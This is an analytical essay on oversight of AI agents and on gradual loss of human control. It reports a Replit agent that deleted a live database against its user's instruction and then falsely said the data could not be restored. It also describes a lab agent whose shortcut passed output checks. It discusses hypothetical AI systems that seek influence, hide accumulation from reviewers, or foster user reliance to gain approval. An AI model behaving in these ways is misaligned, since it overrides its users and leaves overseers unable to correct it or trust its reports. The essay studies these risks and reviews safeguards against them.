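The basic rule can account for this problem. If the sorting step sends a share s of an agent's errors to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors they see, review catches only s × d of all errors. A company can test how often the step flags high-stakes actions in general, but s may be much lower than that rate, because a single misunderstanding can cause both the wrong action and the failure to flag it. If the step flags 99% of high-stakes actions but only half of the wrong ones, a reviewer who catches half of the errors they see will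 catch only a quarter of all errors.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. But agents have also misjudged the stakes in ordinary work. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers can program by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

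Lemkin's instruction could not stop the agent, because the software let it act without his approval. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation said that its rollback feature covered databases. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

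Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This protects customers even if the agent misjudges how serious an action is and nobody is supervising it. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Results that look right

A person who checks everything an agent produces may still miss an error in how it did the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them.

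That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer was within the permitted margin. Anyone who had checked only the answer would have passed it. The researchers found the shortcut when they checked how the agent had produced the answer. With a less typical fly, it would have given a wrong answer.

In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without an error, and the graph still looks plausible.

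Reading the full record of an agent's work can take longer than doing the task. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh therefore argue that a pause button or an approval request is of little use unless the person understands the system, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. They criticize developers for adding approval requests, which are easier to build, instead of a usable account of the agent's work.

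The fieldwork shows what kinds of error reviewers can miss, but not how common those errors are. The laboratory was also looking for failures, so it had more reason to examine the agent's methods than a busy company would.

### Actions that still need a person

Passi and Singh note that when OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Developers differ on which actions are consequential.

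*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, has unusually clear rules. By default, an agent can read records and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs approval to submit a job or to change files elsewhere in the user's home directory. Changes to those other files need approval because one of them might control what the agent may do without permission.

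In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly said that what they let an agent do depended on the risk and the setting, and that they cared whether they could undo an action. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves, even in auto mode.

In medicine, agents appear to have little authority over treatment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that developers had made for AI agents. The medical tools typically did lower-stakes parts of a doctor's job, such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions. Hospitals may have private tools that Stein could not see.

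Stein found that the number of public software packages that let AI agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is about a 34-fold increase, close to the roughly 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds over the same period. But high-stakes financial jobs had more tools for taking action than the pattern across other jobs would predict. The figures do not measure how much money agents moved or how often a person approved a payment. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to confirm large transfers.

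### Which predictions fit

Agents mostly do low-risk work that people can undo, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. This only modestly supports their view, because most office work is low-risk whoever does it. The limits developers set are better evidence. *PegasusAI Studio* requires approval where a mistake could spread, and Replit responded to a deleted database by restricting what its agent could access. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that approving every action would be impractical, and figures from Anthropic and OpenAI strongly support this prediction.

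People approve fewer steps when the work takes longer to check, as the cost-pressure argument implies, but the pressure comes mainly from limited time and attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed 17 developers, mostly at well-funded technology firms, and found that money had little influence on how they supervised agents. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which were easy to check afterward.

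Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, which also supports the argument that review should end where machines make fewer errors. But the commands in that test were clearly dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about cases like the Mythos 5 incident, in which the danger depended on whether the systems were real.

The two main views disagree most about consequential actions. The sessions with every approval request switched off count against the view that high stakes keep people involved. A programmer who switches off all requests to avoid approving harmless commands also loses the chance to review the rare command that could delete a customer's data. Auto mode may well block that command, but if it doesn't and the programmer has left the agent working overnight, nobody will see the deletion until morning.

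## Whether power can be assembled from decisions too small to review

Deleting a customer's database is a single act with high stakes, so one approval request could prevent it. Review is harder to arrange when no single act matters much. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's purchasing, and over a year it renews or drops hundreds of small contracts. Nobody checks them because each is worth so little. By the end of the year, the company may depend on one supplier for nearly everything, although no manager decided that it should.

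### How small decisions add up

An organisation that follows the basic rule reviews a decision only if that decision's own stakes are above the threshold. But influence over money, information, staff or infrastructure can grow through decisions that each have small stakes. An AI system, a firm or a person could therefore gain a great deal of power without making any decision that someone else reviews.

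Whether power can be assembled this way depends on how the effects of the decisions combine. Suppose the machine in the original worked example, with its 1% error rate and $10,000 review threshold, makes 1,000 decisions with $500 at stake in each. If the losses simply add up, the expected loss is $5,000. Checking every decision at $50 each would cost $50,000, so the organisation is right to skip review. The same would be true of a million such decisions, because the expected loss and the cost of review grow in proportion.

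Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the 1,000 decisions together cause a $100 million loss, and that reviewing them as a whole would have a 50% chance of preventing it. That review is then worth $500,000, so it would be worth doing whether it cost $50 or $50,000. Lowering the threshold for reviewing individual decisions would be a poor substitute, because a reviewer who approved 1,000 sensible purchases one at a time might never notice their combined effect.

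The argument works only if the decisions' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, one share in a company gives its owner almost no say, but owning slightly more than half the shares usually lets the owner choose the board. Dependence often works the same way. A company that can replace any one supplier in a week may be unable to replace twenty at once, so decisions that were each reversible can add up to a dependence that isn't.

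In principle, the basic rule can handle this if L includes the effect of earlier decisions. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of decisions and reaches $100 million at the thousandth. The first decision adds $100 to the loss, the 51st adds just over $10,000, and the last adds almost $200,000. Someone who kept count would start reviewing at the 51st decision, when the loss so far was only $250,000. The organisation goes wrong because it judges the stakes by the price, and the 51st decision is recorded as another $500 purchase.

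Long before AI, small decisions added up to large changes that nobody had reviewed as a whole. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, took his title from the economist Alfred Kahn, who had described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but each separately chose to drive, fly or take the bus. Odum saw the same pattern on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half of their marshland between 1950 and 1970, one small tract at a time. He thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked.

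Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, applies a similar idea to AI agents. A user states a goal and the software asks permission for each operation, but the harm can come from the whole sequence. A log might show 47 approvals without showing their combined effect. Huang's main example, the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, fits the argument poorly because that deletion was dangerous by itself. The general point is still sound, but nobody knows how often it matters in practice, partly because Anthropic's study of a million agent actions assessed each one in isolation. Huang notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight without specifying whether it should apply to operations or outcomes. Some programming tools already ask users to approve the intended result before the agent writes any code.

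### Drift that nobody intends

Many small decisions by different people don't necessarily add up to a large shift in power. Suppose 1,000 decisions each move one unit of influence from people to machines or back. If the directions are random, most moves cancel out and the net shift is typically about 30 units. If a cost saving tips 55% of the decisions towards machines, the average net shift is 100 units. If one party steers every decision towards machines, the shift is 1,000 units. A large drift therefore needs a common incentive, and a plan can produce a larger shift from the same number of decisions.

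*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an incentive exists across the whole of society. Markets and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because people do the work that markets and governments depend on. The paper argues that the influence people have through their work is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. As AI takes over the work, people could lose that influence while keeping every formal right they have now.

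The argument covers the economy, culture and government. In the economy, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour and about 70% goes on consumer spending, so the people who do the work also largely decide what firms produce. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities that adopted them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without healthy human communities to spread them. Governments rely on citizens for taxes and on soldiers and police who can refuse an order. States that live off oil exports need their citizens' taxes less and tend to give them less say, and a state that lived off taxes on AI companies might do the same.

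Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to correct a failing economy moves the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, people would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that gained from automation could also use their profits to lobby against limits on it.

Many of the steps in this account are small, such as one firm replacing one clerk, but their joint effect is plausibly larger than the sum of their separate effects, just as a government can ignore one taxpayer who refuses to pay but not all of them. Other steps are large. Replacing an army's soldiers with machines would take budgets, contracts and years of public argument, so people would have many chances to review it. The argument from small decisions is therefore more convincing for jobs and culture than for armies. Kulveit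 and colleagues also reason mostly from history and incentives, and do not measure how far these changes have gone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related drift in 2019. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, he argues that machine learning is much better at goals that people can measure quickly than at goals they cannot. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime, which is easy to measure, and end up suppressing complaints. At first people would notice and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, people could no longer do this unaided, and there might never be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

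This is a problem for reviewers because they often judge decisions by the same measures. A reviewer who relied on Robodebt's accounts, where a wrongful demand looked like a success, would have approved of each demand and of the total. Reviewing decisions together therefore helps only if someone measures the right thing.

Counting the decisions people hand over is not enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that deferring to AI is harmful only when it has effects such as leaving people with a distorted picture of reality or values that are not really their own. A patient who follows good medical advice, for example, has lost no power worth worrying about.

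Drift is also much less serious if people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. This condition is hard to meet, because people routinely delegate work and keep the power to change the rules. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way it could happen. Institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck remove it, and eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge the machines. Christiano described another on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no alternative workforce, and the AI workforce could stop them from reversing the decision.

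### Accumulation on purpose

The second part of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence. Christiano argues that training might produce some by accident, because a system that wanted influence would have a good reason to score well. It would then make itself useful, since useful systems get more work and trust. It would cooperate until people could no longer recover if it stopped, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

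If he is right, a thousand good decisions would be weak evidence that the next one will be good. Under drift, a reviewer can learn something about the rest of the decisions from a sample, because nobody has arranged them. An influence-seeking system would have arranged them, so every decision in the sample could be sound even if others were not.

People can accumulate power this way without AI. In 1922 the Soviet Communist Party made Joseph Stalin its general secretary, a post that many of its leaders saw as administrative but that gave him wide influence over appointments throughout the party. The choice of one provincial official hardly mattered in Moscow, but these officials influenced who went to the party congresses, and by the end of the 1920s Stalin had defeated all his main rivals. The congresses still voted on major questions, but by then his appointments had helped decide who would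 be voting, so requiring a vote on every high-stakes decision gave his rivals little protection.

There is also a case between drift and design, in which a system gains influence as a by-product of pursuing something else. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice and that wants approval. Let ε be the share of occasions on which a person does what the AI advises. A message that encourages reliance raises ε by

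η × (1 − ε),

where η is the strength of the encouragement. Such messages are slightly less helpful, so each one costs the AI some approval at once. But people who rely on the AI approve of it more, so the cost may pay off later.

In Oberman's numerical example, η is 0.01, so no message can raise reliance by more than one percentage point. The AI values approval in each round 5% less than in the round before. If reliance starts at zero and does not fade, his formulas imply that the AI does best by encouraging it for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows the AI's advice about 47% of the time. A reviewer who saw only one message would find little wrong with it. A fixed limit on how far one message may change a person's behaviour would not detect the build-up, because a message can encourage reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

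Oberman compares two safeguards that apply to the relationship as a whole. The first is a cap on ε, which limits how much control the person can lose from then on but does not undo choices the AI has already influenced. The second is to wipe the AI's memory regularly, so that reliance starts again from zero. With the numbers above, the AI never gains from encouraging reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. However, a cap also limits good advice, and a wipe destroys useful memories. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and the result depends on assuming that reliant users give more approval. Oberman proves that harmless-looking steps can add up to a large loss of control, but does not show that real chatbots behave this way.

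### Whether the people in charge would stop it

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of AI takeovers and coups, doubts that everyone could gradually lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) he points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries, and that they have strong reasons to keep that control. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they did what people wanted, truthful AI advisers could also warn these leaders and help them cooperate. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

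He also rejects the economic part of the argument. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies, land and machines, and AI could invest the income for them. Governments could tax whatever the AIs earned.

Relying on self-interest requires leaders to notice the total in time, and Zillow's leaders did not. People may also accept a bad bargain if they won't live long enough to suffer the consequences. In the comments under Davidson's post, one of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI could act freely.

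Another reply from Kulveit's side is that someone can be formally in charge but have little control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. AI systems loyal to a government might likewise serve the institution rather than the person at its head. Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power only after a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. That history supports Davidson's claim that people with power notice when they are losing it and fight back, but it gives less support to his conclusion because the kings lost.

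Davidson's argument also applies to very few people. He accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small number of owners and officials keep theirs, and he regards this as a serious risk. He and Kulveit largely agree that power could shift without anyone seizing it, but they disagree about who would end up with it.

His most practical objection is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. The marshes are some evidence for this, since Massachusetts and Connecticut passed laws to protect their coastal wetlands in the 1960s. But much of the marsh had already been lost by then, and Robodebt continued despite years of public criticism.

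Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival countries, selling products that flatter their users and play down the long-term risks. People who gained from handing over control would adopt beliefs that justified it and dismiss warnings as attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes were unlikely.

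In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that slows them down, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. The pilots' unions that campaign to keep two people in the cockpit are an example of such resistance, which depends on people seeing a change and knowing whom to blame. Pilots can see an empty seat, but the residents of Ithaca had no one other than themselves to oppose.

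### Whether AIs would have to collude

The economist Tyler Cowen called Kulveit's paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but it did not convince him. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. He writes that a single person has always been almost powerless against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against anyone except serious criminals. He sees no reason to expect AIs to unite against humans either. He thinks AIs in China and America are unlikely to cooperate much and cheap copies of leading models should spread ownership widely, and he expects checks and balances to last forever.

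An AI that tried to gather power would face rival AIs whose owners would have reasons to expose it. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI would deliberately accumulate power, but it is weaker if most of the rivals are copies of a few models, because copies may share the same aims and miss the same warning signs.

It is largely irrelevant to drift, which does not require collusion. The people who filled in the marshes had similar incentives but did not collude, and the same was true of Ithaca's travellers. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say their scenario needs no deliberate scheme by AI systems.

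Cowen's question about who was ever in control is harder to dismiss, because humanity as a whole has never steered its economy or culture and so cannot lose that ability. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect people to lose their usefulness, which gave even bad rulers a reason to keep them alive and fairly content. There is some evidence for Cowen here too, since rich countries support millions of retired people. But retired people vote and have working relatives, and nobody knows how well a society would treat its members if it needed hardly any of them.

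### Rules that count the total

Institutions have dealt with the problem of small decisions for decades by writing rules about totals.

| Rule | What it adds up | Whose actions count together | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reporting | Cash paid in or taken out in a day | One person's, or those made on that person's behalf | The bank files a report with the government |
| US share disclosure | Voting shares in a public company | One owner's, or those of people acting together | The owner must tell the public |
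| US merger control | A series of company purchases | One buyer's | The authorities may investigate and sue |
| EU environmental assessment | Effects of a project and others near it | Anyone's | The authority considers the total before approving the project |

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The federal rule *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) treats several transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. Adding transactions together requires a common unit, in this case money, and someone who can see all the transactions and connect them to a person. Exceeding the limit requires a report but not a review, and banks file about 20 million reports a year, too many for officials to study each one. Inflation also makes a fixed limit stricter over time. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know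 Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds.

Share disclosure rules work differently because they apply to an owner's total stake, whether it was bought in one purchase or many. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must generally disclose the stake within five business days, along with any plans for the company. But the rule relies on owners to report promptly. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk, alleging that he had disclosed his stake in Twitter 11 days late in 2022 and so underpaid other shareholders by at least $150 million.

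Companies must notify the US authorities before large mergers, but a buyer could acquire many small rivals without any one purchase being large enough to require notice. In guidelines published in 2023, the authorities said they could examine a whole series of acquisitions. That year the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, accusing it of buying more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas and then raising prices. The purchases had begun about ten years earlier. The authorities can look back as far as they like, but by then the practices have merged, and separating them is much harder than blocking a sale.

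Environmental assessment is the only one of the four that adds up the actions of unconnected people. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had required assessments for peat extraction and other projects only above a certain size. Smaller peat works had gone ahead without assessment while the bogs kept shrinking. The court held that a country could not use a size limit that ignored the combined effect of the projects below it, which is almost exactly the argument from small decisions.

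Such assessments need a forecast of how the effects combine and an authority that can refuse the next project. They are also slow. Full environmental impact statements in the United States took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. US rules had required agencies to consider cumulative effects since 1978, but the White House withdrew those rules in 2025 to speed up permits.

### Totals for AI agents with many owners

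A US ruling about cash suggests how a similar rule might work for AI agents. *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), from FinCEN, the agency that fights money laundering, concerns a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of a money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to file a currency transaction report. Similarly, an AI agent working for one customer cannot see what other agents are doing, but the provider that runs them all may be able to.

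The ruling was simple because both payments came from the same customer. When agents work for different owners, it is less clear whose actions to add together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all, unless the facts show otherwise, such as when the businesses share employees. By that reasoning, a thousand firms that use copies of one AI model for purchasing might count as a single buyer. But a few models may soon do the purchasing for much of the economy, and a rule that treated all of a model's customers as one buyer would flag almost everything.

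The 5% rule has a similar difficulty. It combines the holdings of people who act together, which usually means they have some understanding with each other. Copies of a model could buy the same shares for a thousand clients without any such understanding, because they reason alike. If the AI company had the power to vote those shares, existing law might well treat it as an owner. If each client kept that power, no one would have a stake to disclose, and arguably no one would have gained control of anything.

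Drift among many owners is more like the case of the Irish bogs. An authority could track an industry-wide total and tighten the rules as it rose, whether or not anyone had planned the increase. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much power was moving, but not who was gaining it. A four-year assessment would be too slow for agents that make thousands of decisions an hour, so the limits would have to be set in advance.

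Totals are much easier to track inside one organisation. The company in the first example could have a person review the whole pattern each time unreviewed spending reached $10,000, or every 20 decisions. Fifty such reviews at $50 each would cost $2,500, compared with $50,000 for checking every decision. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of the $100 million loss by more than 1 in 40,000, so even much more careful and expensive reviews could be worthwhile.

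Access to information and influence over staff are harder to add up than money, so for these it may be better to copy the 5% rule and examine what a system holds. Once a month, someone could list the accounts an agent can spend from, the data it can read, the machines it can change and the people who take instructions from it. The list would show a dangerous accumulation even if every step towards it had looked reasonable and nobody had recorded the steps.

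The AI provider is usually best placed to make such a list across many organisations, but to add up what its agents do, it would have to examine the private business of all its customers. It would then know more about the economy than any of them, so someone outside the company would need to keep track of the provider's power too.
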